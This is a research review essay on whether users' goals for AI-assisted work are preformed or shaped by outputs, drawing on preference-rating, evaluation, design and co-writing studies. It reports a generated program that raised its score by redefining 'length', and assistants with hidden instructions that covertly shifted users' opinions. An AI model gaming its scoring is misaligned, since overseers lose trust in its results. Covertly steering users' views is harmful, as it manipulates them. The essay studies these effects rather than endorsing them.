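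They sorted the cases by what the person seemed to be judging. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers people give without having an opinion, because nothing in the greeting or factual answer being rated explained such different scores. Another 14 were constructed preferences, where a response could reasonably look good or bad depending on what the person had in mind. For example, one person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled opinion.

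These proportions apply only to cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The paper also gives very different figures for how common inconsistency is. In its main analysis of PRISM, scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the near-identical pairs, but a check that counted far more pairs gave about 55%. The sorting also depends on the researchers' judgment of the content. The scores can't show whether a person constructed an opinion of the Kanye answer or had two stable opinions, one about its balance and one about its evasiveness.

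Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, most people's ratings were similar, with 71% of the paired ratings within 15 points of each other and 17% more than 30 points apart. In an extreme case, one person gave 100 points to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing shutdown mechanisms. The researchers treat these requests as equivalent, though a reader could take the second for an engineering question until the last few words.

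When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by dividing the variation in a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who thinks that some privacy requests are dangerous and others harmless will have a high ratio, and so may be classed as inconsistent, even if they would give the same ratings again.

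People with lower ratios rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.19 points on average, so removing people with higher ratios shifts the result toward harmful and does more than reduce noise. The change in verdicts came from simulations that drew five raters at a time. According to the appendix, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only people with below-median ratios voted, and on 11 when only people with above-median ratios did. These counts don't show which verdicts were right. It would also help to know how many verdicts change between two random halves of the raters, since groups of five often differ by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

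### A swapped answer

In *Aligning to Illusions*, a March 2026 preprint, Wenbin Wu tested for choice blindness on the same kind of task. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each chose the better of two AI responses in 20 trials. In four of those trials, the next page showed them the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify their choice.

People objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. One person chose a fairly good explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response, which says that Lucifer is a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

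The 91% figure includes several kinds of behaviour. In 42 trials, people's reasons referred to the swapped response, as in the Lucifer case. In 69, the reasons fitted the response they had actually chosen, so they had apparently kept their opinion and either overlooked the swap or not mentioned it. In the remaining 71, the reasons were too vague to tell (for example, "Good response. I like it"). People therefore clearly adopted the other response in only about one trial in five. Language models did most of the classifying, with manual checks, and Wu notes that more human validation would help.

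Wu calls the wider difficulty a "preference construction problem", meaning that the way developers collect feedback shapes the preferences they collect. The swaps are only indirect evidence for this, because an ordinary rating platform doesn't swap anything and would store the person's original choice. The experiment shows that people can defend a judgment they didn't make, which is a reason to distrust written justifications. It doesn't show that the original judgment would have changed if the platform had asked differently. Ghafouri and colleagues' pairs of reworded prompts come closer to testing that.

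Wu also reversed some of the labels used to train reward models, to see how much damage unreliable judgments could do. Reversing 10% lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably miss. Reversing 16% halved the average gap between a smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected responses, and reversing 33% did the same in a larger model. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart did much more damage than reversing those on the easiest 30%. The theory predicts that people will construct their preferences mostly on such close calls.

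Wu tested 15 language models as judges, calmly and falsely telling them that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, and six accepted the claim in 4% to 33% of trials. When Wu instead reported their choice correctly and pressed them to reconsider, most changed it. Simulated users and judges built from language models may therefore have unstable preferences too, although the causes may differ from those in people.

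### From a single choice to a long piece of work

Unlike these participants, the essay writer wrote the request and lived through the events in the story. The writer will also read the essay many times, can return to an earlier version, and may put their name on it. Someone comparing two chatbot answers about Lucifer for a small payment has little reason to form a lasting opinion of either.

This should make some parts of the goal harder to influence than others. People noticed more swaps in questions about their moral views than in questions about faces, and they would probably notice a changed fact about their own friendship even more readily. If a model turned the unpaid loan into a stolen car, the writer would object. If it made a plain paragraph slightly wistful, they might not object, and might sincerely explain why wistfulness suited the story. The experiments therefore seem to apply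 better to tone, emphasis and arrangement than to content the writer supplied.

The effect of how a question is asked should carry over to generative AI too. A writer comparing two openings can see that one is funnier, and may choose it for that reason. Reading the same opening alone, they might judge it by whether it sounds like them. The Boltzmann rule, which assistants can use to infer goals from choices, assumes that each option has a fixed value to the writer. If that value depends partly on whether the options appear together, a system could infer a taste for comedy from a side-by-side comparison, and the writer could then dislike every comic draft it produces.

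Consistent behaviour is also weaker evidence of a settled goal than it appears. Kim and colleagues' participants seldom reversed themselves, but coherent arbitrariness suggests that people might be consistent even while constructing a goal, because their later answers follow from the first. Some replications of anchoring found weaker effects, so it is unclear how far an anchor can shift that first answer.

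Long work also differs from the experiments in other ways. The students chose between two bets that someone else had written, and couldn't ask for a third. A writer can reject every option and describe a new one, or write the paragraph themselves. A language model can also respond to what the writer says, and its suggestions can shift people's opinions. Each paragraph the writer accepts limits what fits in the next, so they may later have good reasons for an early preference that was nearly arbitrary, because the rest of the essay now depends on it.

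A preference formed on the spot could fade or last. If Simonson is right, a passing influence will fade and the writer will return to what suits them, perhaps when they reread the essay a week later and find its wistfulness embarrassing. If the early choice works like imprinting, it will hold and become the standard for judging later ones. Most of the experiments here lasted an hour or two at most, so they can't settle this. Wu leaves for future work whether preferences stay stable when people judge again and how they drift over repeated use of AI systems.

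## Do users change what they want after seeing outputs?

People constantly revise their requests to generative AI, and researchers have watched programmers, dietitians, mathematicians and designers do it. But a revised request doesn't always mean that the person wants something new. Suppose the essay writer reads the second draft and types "make it more restrained". They may have wanted restraint all along and forgotten to say so. They may have had no opinion about how much emotion to show until they read the draft, and are now adding a detail. They may have asked for intimacy earlier and changed their mind. Or they may still want the same moderate warmth, but ask for more restraint than they really want because they have noticed that this model overdoes everything.

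The writer's message is the same whether they added a detail, gave up a wish, forgot to mention something earlier, or learned to work around the model. What they want has changed only in the first two cases. Even an added detail may express a taste the writer already had, so a study that only observes revisions can't show whether people discover or construct their goals. It can show how often people begin without a settled goal only if it can distinguish all four cases, and most studies can distinguish only some of them.

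### Standards that change during grading

Developers who build products on language models often write criteria for good output, then have code or another model check thousands of outputs against them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine such developers using a tool called EvalGen. EvalGen suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs good or bad, and looks for automatic checks that agree with the marks. The outputs came from a model that extracted entities, such as Nike, from tweets.

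In a study by Shankar and colleagues, five of the nine participants wanted to change their criteria as they graded outputs. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first marked down any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied between outputs, both wanted to accept an output if most of its entities were proper nouns. The researchers call this criteria drift, meaning that looking at outputs changes a person's standards for them. They describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria.

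Adding a criterion and loosening one probably have different causes. A developer who sees a hashtag in the output and adds a rule against hashtags may have always disliked them. The two developers who relaxed the proper-noun rule may still have preferred a perfect list but stopped expecting one from this model. Shankar and colleagues describe the reinterpreted criteria as a better fit to the model's behaviour, which could mean that the developers' standards changed or that they learned what the model could do. The grades are an unreliable guide, since one developer twice marked an output bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

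The researchers also supplied the task, because the developers' own data might have been confidential. Someone who has never thought about entities in tweets will have few settled criteria for them, even if they have firm criteria for their own product.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with another hour or two of grading, because the criteria depended on the particular outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce new outputs. They compare the developers to judges, who never finish working out a legal standard because new cases keep arriving, and to teachers who revise a grading rubric as they mark. The comparison with teachers could also support the opposite conclusion. A teacher who changes the rubric halfway through a pile of essays may have wanted the same things from an essay throughout, and may just be learning which mistakes this class makes.

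In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) saw similar revisions among 15 practitioners, who did six tasks each and ran 131 evaluations in total. The practitioners made criteria more specific or more general, and sometimes changed their own verdicts. But they were trying to get an AI judge's verdicts to match their own, so they may often have reworded a criterion to get the judge to apply it as intended, without changing what they meant. Some switched to a different AI judge instead.

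*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) reports that many evaluation tools still ask users for criteria before showing them any outputs, and it presents a scoring tool that works from outputs instead. Setting criteria in advance is even harder for scoring, because people using a scale from one to five need criteria that separate a four from a five, and they find these by comparing outputs.

### Criteria written before and after

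Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, come closer to testing what people can say about their goals before they see any output. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers, and ten people who had used a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant read a prompt, such as a request for dietary advice from a woman with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. An interviewer helped by asking questions such as what information the answer should include. After about ten minutes, the participant read three answers from 2024 models and spent about 15 minutes revising the criteria or adding to them. Each participant did this for three prompts.

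The table gives the average number of criteria per person for some of the nutrition themes. The "after" columns count only criteria that people added or revised after reading the answers.

| Criteria about | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Clients, before | Clients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
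| Being easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Before reading the answers, the dietitians listed criteria about nutrients and safety but none about whether a client could understand the advice. Afterwards, understandability was one of their most common themes. The clients mentioned formatting from the start. People seem to have been able to state in advance what they dealt with every day, which was the content of the advice for dietitians and the experience of reading it for clients.

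Some of the new criteria clearly express wishes the participants already had. After a model recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added that the answer should recommend neither. She had presumably disapproved of both for years but had not thought to rule them out. Another dietitian read an answer that opened with its verdict on a breakfast cereal, and added that answers should say right away whether a food is a good choice. It is less clear whether she already held this view. All the groups added criteria based on features they had just seen, such as headings and bullet points, and Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting to the outputs.

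The study can't show that anyone stopped wanting something. The dietitians wrote fewer criteria about follow-up questions after reading the answers, but they may still have held their earlier ones. The study also had no group that spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without reading answers. The interviewers had asked everyone to revise or add criteria, so the dietitians would probably have written some of the new ones without seeing the answers.

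### Mathematicians and "intentmaking"

Bäuerle and colleagues' study of AlphaEvolve lasted longer than these, and its participants worked on their own problems. For three months, 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe used the system on research questions in combinatorics, geometry and probability, running more than 2,300 experiments, or roughly 200 each. Bäuerle and colleagues coined the term "intentmaking" for what they saw, and define it as discovering, framing and refining a problem by interacting with an AI system. They pair it with sensemaking, the work of interpreting the results.

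To start an experiment, a mathematician describes the problem, supplies a simple first program and writes a function that scores candidate solutions. Some mathematicians deliberately left much of this to an assistant. One said it was easier to see what the assistant guessed and correct it than to think for long about what they wanted. They would then run a few short experiments, look at the results and adjust the setup before starting a run lasting several days.

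A mathematician was looking for a small set of hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) that would slice every edge of a shape. The score counted only whole hyperplanes, so it didn't reflect progress toward a solution with one fewer. The mathematician asked about giving partial scores, and a member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested letting the search miss some edges at a high penalty. The scoring function changed, but the mathematician still wanted the fewest hyperplanes that slice every edge.

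Other revisions closed loopholes. One program raised its score by creating a new kind of list that redefined "length". The user had never asked for an honest measure of length because nobody would think to, so forbidding the trick made an unstated wish explicit.

Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish experiments that taught people about the mathematical problem from those that taught them how AlphaEvolve behaves. This separates learning what the system can do from the other three cases, at least in principle. They logged every experiment but don't report how many were of each kind, so the 2,300 figure measures how much people revised, not how often their goals changed. The interviews suggest that many goals were firm. Users often knew what answer they were looking for, and one user could tell that a run was approaching the interesting region around −0.5 but would probably never reach it.

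The study's setting may also have encouraged trial and error. The mathematicians had no strict limits on computing costs, and the team that built the interface ran the study. People who had to pay for each run might have thought longer before starting one.

### Do programmers know what they want?

Bäuerle and colleagues contrast mathematical discovery with programming. In their introduction, they write that the intent of someone working with a coding agent is "largely known" and that the challenge is to communicate it. Later, they write that developers rarely work from fixed specifications and increasingly engage in intentmaking themselves. For this second claim, they cite Barke, James and Polikarpova (2023), on how programming with AI shifts developers towards exploration, and Mozannar and colleagues (2024), on the effort of checking generated code. But exploring or checking code doesn't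 prove that a developer's goal is unsettled. A programmer who checks code is comparing it with some standard, and one who explores may be choosing between two ways of reaching the same result.

The participants in Shankar and colleagues' study, all expert programmers, offer more direct evidence. One said that when Python code can do a check, they already have an implementation in mind and can verify it quickly. The same person was "lost" about what a good implementation of another criterion would be, and refined their rule on hashtags only after grading several outputs. Another said they would look at how word counts were distributed across a batch of outputs before deciding what length was unacceptable, even though counting words is easy to program.

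Similarly, a programmer who asks for a function that removes duplicate customers may know exactly what it is for but not have decided whether two people with the same surname at the same address are duplicates. They may only think about it when the function deletes one of them. So the claim that intent is largely known seems right about the purpose of code, but less so about thresholds and unusual cases. Likewise, the mathematicians knew they wanted to pack more spheres but had to work out how to pose the problem. The contrast between the two groups is therefore weaker than Bäuerle and colleagues suggest, though nobody in these studies counted how often programmers' requirements change.

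### Designers who say what they want first

Two studies recorded people's intentions during design work. In *IdeaBlocks*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) asked seven people with graphic design experience to spend 40 minutes using image generators to explore mascots for their company or university department. Each time they generated an image, a pop-up asked what they wanted and expected. Afterwards they said whether the result matched and, if not, why. This produced 158 records.

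Of the studies here, this one has the best method for telling the cases apart. If someone tells the pop-up that they want a friendly cat but their prompt says only "cat", friendliness is an unstated wish. If they first mention friendliness after seeing a menacing cat, it is at least new to their thinking. If they blame the generator for the mismatch, they are learning about the system. However, asking people for an intention may lead them to form one. Choi and colleagues used the records to describe the intentions and don't report how often the intentions changed.

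They found that the designers rarely described a fixed target. Instead, the designers talked about which property to vary (for example, the creature or the drawing style), where to centre the search, and how far to stray from that centre. Someone who asks for cats, but strange ones, has no particular mascot in mind but does want the search to centre on cats and stray far from ordinary ones. The generators gave the designers no way to set how far to stray, so some typed phrases like "various styles". A system that treated such phrases as a sign of confusion would misinterpret a deliberate request.

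Another reason revisions can be misleading is that, in the records, changing one part of a text prompt often altered other parts of the image. If a designer asks for a blue background and the cat turns into a dog, they will ask for a cat next. In a transcript, this could look like a new goal even though they wanted a cat all along. The models in the study date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may be better at leaving the rest of an image unchanged.

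In *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people aged 20 to 27 to design interfaces for planning a trip and for moving to a new city. They had a chatbot, a notepad, a drawing canvas and a tool that turned descriptions into interactive mock-ups, and they thought aloud as they worked. All 12 set out their goals in phases, starting with a basic request to get a first result.

Xu and colleagues conclude that intent emerges through interaction, but their quotations support more than one reading. One participant wanted a first version to "see how far it is from the final requirement", which suggests that the requirement already existed. Another said that "after I see something, I might have different ideas". A third asked for a bookmark function and assumed that people could also delete bookmarks, which is an unstated wish. Of the 12 participants, 11 had a poor idea of what the AI could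 do, and some avoided the drawing canvas because they doubted that it would understand their sketches, so nearly everyone was learning about the system while working out the design. Before the second task, the researchers also showed participants videos of existing tools, which could have given them new ideas as easily as their own mock-ups did.

### Prompts for pictures and worlds

Mahdavi Goloujeh, Sullivan and Magerko (2024), in *Is It AI or Is It Me?*, interviewed 19 people who already used a text-to-image tool. They report that users face barriers to getting the AI to match their intent and to learning to write prompts. Users can face both barriers even when they know exactly what picture they want. Interviews are a poor way to find out whether they knew, because people are recalling their intent after choosing a picture and may remember having wanted that picture from the start.

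In *From Prompts to Worlds*, Pyae (2026) asked 24 participants to create any 3D world they liked with Marble, a commercial system that turns text into scenes a user can move through, and recorded their prompts as they wrote them. Participants thought aloud and could keep refining until they were satisfied or chose to stop. Most started from something in their own lives. One took part on Christmas Day and asked for a lobby with a family laughing, and another wanted the countryside from a Korean drama.

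The revisions mostly added things to the scene, such as beach chairs, a festival or night time. People seldom said where anything should go or how large it should be, and when they did, the images often didn't reflect it. Pyae attributes this to the difficulty of describing space in words, so people may have had a layout in mind that they couldn't convey. When small changes had no visible effect, some rewrote the whole prompt, which could be mistaken for a change of mind.

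Each world usually took 8 to 16 minutes to generate, but sometimes more than 30. Some participants got tired of waiting and stopped, and one ran out of credits before the third world. Their last prompts show how far they got, but they may have wanted much more. Because participants explained their decisions aloud, Pyae could tell who was satisfied from who had run out of credits, which a log of prompts alone would not show.

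### What conversation logs leave out

*ThoughtTrace* (2026) sorts messages from ordinary conversations with language models, in which people pursued their own tasks, by how each message relates to what came before. Of these messages, 25.2% were first requests, 57.0% extended or built on the previous task, 12.5% were completely new requests, 2.9% retried or revised the previous task, and 2.3% asked for a variation. Excluding first requests, about 76% of messages were extensions and only about 7% were retries or variations.

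The paper takes this as a sign that users rarely need to rephrase or retry their requests. But cases are hardest to separate in the "extension" category, which would include both a user who remembers to mention the word limit and a user who has just realised that they want a section on costs. Even "make it more restrained" could count as an extension or a revision of the essay.

Having a model infer users' goals from the text has the same problem. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations, instructed a model to list each user's intentions in order and skip social messages such as "Okay". The intentions are easy to read in its example, where the user wants to reverse a list in Python and then know the weather in Tokyo. But if the essay writer types "okay" to a draft they have stopped trying to improve, the list will not show that they gave up on the tone.

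People also do much of their revising outside the conversation. In *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) studied eight people who used language models at work at least ten times a week, five of them software developers. Seven edited outputs by hand rather than asking for revisions. One had become "scared to ask for changes" because a new version might spoil what already worked. Another copied single paragraphs into new chats to work on them, where each would look like a first request. Chat logs can therefore miss a change in what someone wants, or show a new conversation when the person's goal hasn't changed.

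### How common unformed goals are

The answer depends heavily on what researchers count. Change looks common if they count people, since five of the nine developers grading outputs wanted to revise their criteria and all 12 interface designers set out their goals in phases. It looks rare if they count reversals, which Kim and colleagues confirmed in 4 of 75 writing conversations. Both can be true if people mostly add to what they want and seldom take anything back.

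The most plausible reading is that people often start open-ended work without having settled some details they care about. These details tend to concern presentation, style and thresholds more than facts or purposes. When there is an outside test of success, as in the mathematicians' problems, people more often start with a settled goal and need to work out how to reach it.

This estimate is weak. Five people out of nine gives a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 86%, even assuming a random sample of developers. The researchers also often chose the tasks. Choi and colleagues picked mascot design because it was open-ended, so the designers probably didn't start with a finished mascot in mind. Several of these studies were groundwork for a tool to help people whose intentions evolve, which gave the researchers a reason to notice such changes. Much of the evidence is also self-reported.

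A better study would use people's own work, such as a cover letter they need to send. Participants would first practise with the system on something else, so that fewer of their later revisions came from learning how it behaves. Before participants saw a draft, researchers would question them in detail and have them mark each aspect of the letter as settled, unimportant, or undecided but important. Half of them, chosen at random, would then work with drafts while the others spent the same time thinking and making notes. If both groups settled the same number of undecided aspects, the drafts would not have made the difference.

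After each revision, the person would explain why they made it before seeing the next draft, as in Choi and colleagues' study. These explanations would still need a check, because people in the choice blindness experiments readily explained choices they hadn't made. The letter study could borrow a method from *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), in which participants rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves and rated the same control idea both times. The researchers subtracted each person's change on the control idea from their later ratings. In the letter study, everyone could rate the same sample opening at the start and at the end. Someone who gives a gushing paragraph 8 out of 10 before working on the letter and 5 afterwards has probably changed their standard, whatever reasons they gave along the way.

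About 100 people per type of task would be enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share who start with unsettled details. Detailed questions can help people form a goal, so a third group would see the drafts without answering any questions, and the researchers would compare how often each group revised its requests.

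## Would different outputs have led to a different goal?

Researchers can test whether different drafts would have led the essay writer to a different goal by comparing people who make the same request but see different drafts.

Suppose 200 people each ask for a personal essay about a hard lesson, and 100 of them, chosen at random, get a restrained first draft while the other 100 get a comic one. Everyone then revises as much as they like with the same assistant and says which tone they want in the end. If people have a latent taste in tone, and 60% are disposed to prefer restraint, the groups should converge, with about 60 people in each wanting restraint. If people form the goal from what they see, the groups should still differ, with perhaps 80 wanting restraint after a restrained first draft and 45 after a comic one.

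The coin toss rules out a selection effect like the one Chen and Risen identified. Without the coin toss, people who already like comedy might get comic drafts because they worded their requests playfully.

Let p₁ be the share of people who want restraint after a restrained first draft, and p₂ the share who want it after a comic one. Then the first draft determined which tone people wanted for at least p₁ − p₂ of them, which here is 0.80 − 0.45, or 35 people in 100. The true number may be higher, because some people react against whichever draft they see first. They would find a restrained draft dull and ask for jokes, and find a comic draft crass and ask for restraint. Each of them cancels out one person who goes along with the first draft, so equal shares wouldn't prove that the drafts had no effect.

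The experiments closest to this test randomly varied an assistant's suggestions, but they measured opinions rather than goals.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. It was built on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society when assisting one group and bad when assisting the other. These participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

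Independent judges then labelled each sentence. In the control group, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad and 28% that it is good. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Both effects had a size of d = 0.5, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

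The assistants had a smaller effect on people's stated opinions. In a later survey, 35% of the control group said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). By the same reasoning as for the essays, at least ten in 100 people who used the favourable assistant gave an answer they would not have given after writing alone. If opinions followed a bell curve, a d of 0.22 would put 59% of the favourable group above the control group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by about as much (d = 0.19).

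An ordinary assistant might have influenced people less. In early trials, GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued strongly for a view, so Jakesch and colleagues inserted a reminder of its assigned opinion just before the writer's latest sentence. Without such a reminder, an assistant would be more likely to reinforce the view a writer first expresses than to oppose it.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because stating an opinion might have committed people to it. They asked people at the end what they had thought beforehand, but the assistant had slightly shifted those recollections too. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups valid, but it can't show which individuals changed their opinions.

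Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues filled that gap in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions weeks before the writing task. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant based on GPT-4 moved from their earlier positions toward the assistant's, while the control group's positions did not change. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, made no difference.

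The first experiment, with 1,485 people, was about standardised testing. Opinions in the group with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point from the control group's on a five-point scale. Reading a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before writing alone had a weaker effect on a third group. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of assisted writers who accepted no suggestions. This last comparison is weaker evidence than the others because people chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who accepted none may have differed from the control group to begin with.

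Williams-Ceci offers three possible mechanisms. People may adjust the attitude they report to match what they have written. They may infer their attitude from what they have written, as the essay writer might accept three restrained paragraphs and conclude that they like restraint. Or the suggestions may make one side's arguments come to mind more easily. The second mechanism looks most like creating a goal. Under the third, the influence should weaken once the person sees the other options.

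### Staying close to the first example

Designers use the term fixation for a similar effect, in which someone stays close to the features of an early example and considers fewer alternatives. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) in which novice designers fixated more when they used image generators. Their ideas were also fewer, less varied and less original.

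This shows that generated images can narrow a search. It is weaker evidence of what the designers wanted, because a designer can stop near the example out of fatigue or because the next image looks good enough. To show that the example shaped the goal, a study would have to give two groups different examples and then offer both groups a good design of each kind.

Ram and colleagues cite a virtual reality experiment that suggests how an option can turn into a goal. Fifteen people furnished a bedroom in three ways: by picking single pieces of furniture from a few suggestions, by arranging rough outlines first, or by starting from a complete room that a generative model had laid out. People tended to leave things where they were when they started from a complete room. One said that if the bed was already in a certain place, they might keep it there. But choosing single pieces gave people new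 ideas for the room. One participant saw a bright yellow-green bed among three options and thought of making it the theme of the room, then saw a bunk bed and imagined a room for two children.

Nothing suggests that this person arrived wanting a yellow-green room, although they may always have liked bright colours. If the options had included a grey bed instead, the room would probably have turned out differently. That is plausible but untested, because the study did not randomise which beds people saw. The same limitation weakens the evidence from Chier and colleagues' study, in which trial portfolios led 12 artists to reconsider how they wanted to present their work. All of them started with the same thirteen sample layouts, including a clothesline, a desk and a card catalogue, so the study can't show what they would have wanted after seeing a different set.

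### When different people's work grows alike

If outputs shape goals, people who use the same model should come to want similar things. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies of opinionated assistants, calls the influence "the subtlest of manipulations". The article raises the possibility that one biased model with many users could shift a whole population's position on a policy.

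The existing evidence is mostly about text. According to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), a growing body of work finds that models favour particular word choices, tones and rhetorical patterns, which makes AI-assisted writing different from what people write alone. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who wrote with suggestions produced shorter, more predictable texts with more standard phrases. In a brainstorming experiment by Guo and colleagues, people's ideas reflected the values of the chatbot they worked with, whether or not those values matched their own. This did not make the ideas better or worse.

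But people's texts can become more alike without their goals doing so. An essay writer may leave in a stock phrase about "the weight of silence" because they don't mind it, rather than because they want it. In the virtual reality study, an expert who reviewed the rooms found that those made with the model's help had more kinds of furniture and richer colours, but also that furniture blocked windows and, in one bedroom, the doorway. The model did not account for daylight or movement, so several people made rooms with the same kind of fault, which presumably none of them wanted.

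Similarity between users also complicates the coin-toss test, because people can agree just from having seen the same material, as Dorst and Cross's designers did about the newspapers. Suppose everyone's later drafts come from an assistant that tends to write warm, reflective prose. Both groups may end up wanting that, whichever draft came first. The experiment therefore needs at least two assistants with different styles, and a second coin toss to decide which one each user gets.

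### Taking a suggestion for one's own idea

It would be simpler to ask people afterwards where their goal came from, but Ram and colleagues warn that they may not remember. "Induced" intents arise when people repeatedly accept a system's suggestions and come to believe the ideas were their own. Ram and colleagues cite the virtual reality study for this warning, but its interviews mainly support a different worry, that people follow suggestions they know aren't theirs. Participants felt least in control when the model supplied a whole room, and one said it didn't feel fully like their own design.

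Zindulka and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence. They gave 184 people eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and asked for five short ideas on each. Participants then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They came up with half of the ideas and wrote half of the sentences alone, and had to copy the rest from a chatbot. About a week later, participants read their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. If they remembered working on one, they said whether the idea, and then the sentence, had come from them alone or with AI support.

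The table shows how often people claimed that the idea was their own, calculated from the accuracy estimates in the paper.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Idea later claimed as one's own |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Person | 62.3% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 20.7% |

When people had explained a chatbot's idea in their own words, they claimed the idea as theirs almost as often as they claimed their own ideas that the chatbot had explained. They seem to have judged where an idea came from partly by who had written the explanation. They also overestimated how many ideas they had attributed correctly. An essay writer who accepts the model's suggestion of restraint and then rewrites two paragraphs to match is in much the same position as the people in the third row, and a week later may well say they always wanted the essay that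 way.

The problem is probably smaller for goals than the experiment suggests. Participants saw only the sentences, without the original ideas, so their own style was a misleading clue to whose idea it was. They also had little reason to care whether an idea about ocean plastic had been theirs. Misremembering who thought of something is also different from mistaking a new wish for an old one, since a writer may have admired restrained essays for twenty years even if the model mentioned restraint first.

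Several systems record who contributed what, so that people don't have to rely on memory. HaLLMark saves a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions throughout the writing process, and IdeationWeb colours the points in a mind map according to whether a person or the AI added them. CoExploreDS, a tool for exploring design problems, marks which party supplied each part of the intent. Ram and colleagues found such marking rare among the systems they reviewed. They propose that these records show people which parts of an intent came from them and help assign responsibility for the consequences of acting on it.

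A record like this can correct a false memory. If the log shows that the word "restrained" first appeared in the assistant's third message, the writer can ask whether they want restraint or just went along with it. But the log can't show which, because the writer may already have been disposed to like restraint before the assistant mentioned it. The log may also miss influence that leaves no trace in the text. Someone who reads the suggestions and accepts none would appear as the sole author, yet in the standardised testing experiment such people's opinions had shifted too. To catch this, a system would have to save everything it showed the person, including what they ignored.

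### Learning, saved effort and refusal

Some explanations of these results don't involve anyone forming a new goal. A person who reads a good argument and changes their mind has learned something, and an essay writer may learn from a draft that a restrained ending can be moving. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that learning explains the whole effect. They would have expected persuasive arguments to move the posts gradually toward the assistant's view, but the difference was there from the first sentence. Few participants noticed any slant. The weaker effect of reading a fixed list also suggests that learning isn't the whole explanation, although people may forget a list they read in advance more easily than an argument that appears mid-sentence.

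Saved effort explains more of what people wrote. Participants earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and accepting suggestions helped them reach the required five sentences sooner. Those who finished in under 160 seconds differed most from the control group, by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. But those who took four to six minutes still differed by 0.20, so haste wasn't the only cause. It is also harder to see how haste would change people's survey answers, which required no writing, unless they were trying to be consistent with their posts.

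The larger objection is that an opinion about social media isn't a goal for a piece of work. Most people had years of experience with social media before the study, so the writing task could add only a little. A first draft might have more influence on an essay that doesn't exist yet, at least on its tone. The experiments did change the posts more than the survey answers (d = 0.5 against about 0.2), but a post can contain arguments that its writer never wanted to make, so a change in its content isn't necessarily a change in the writer's goal.

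People also reject much of what they see. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any words from the model, and about a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether an array of 12 faces was more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI system's answer. When the system disagreed with them, they changed their answer only about a third of the time.

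Unlike a choice of tone, such a judgement has a right answer, so people may be more or less open to influence when they write.

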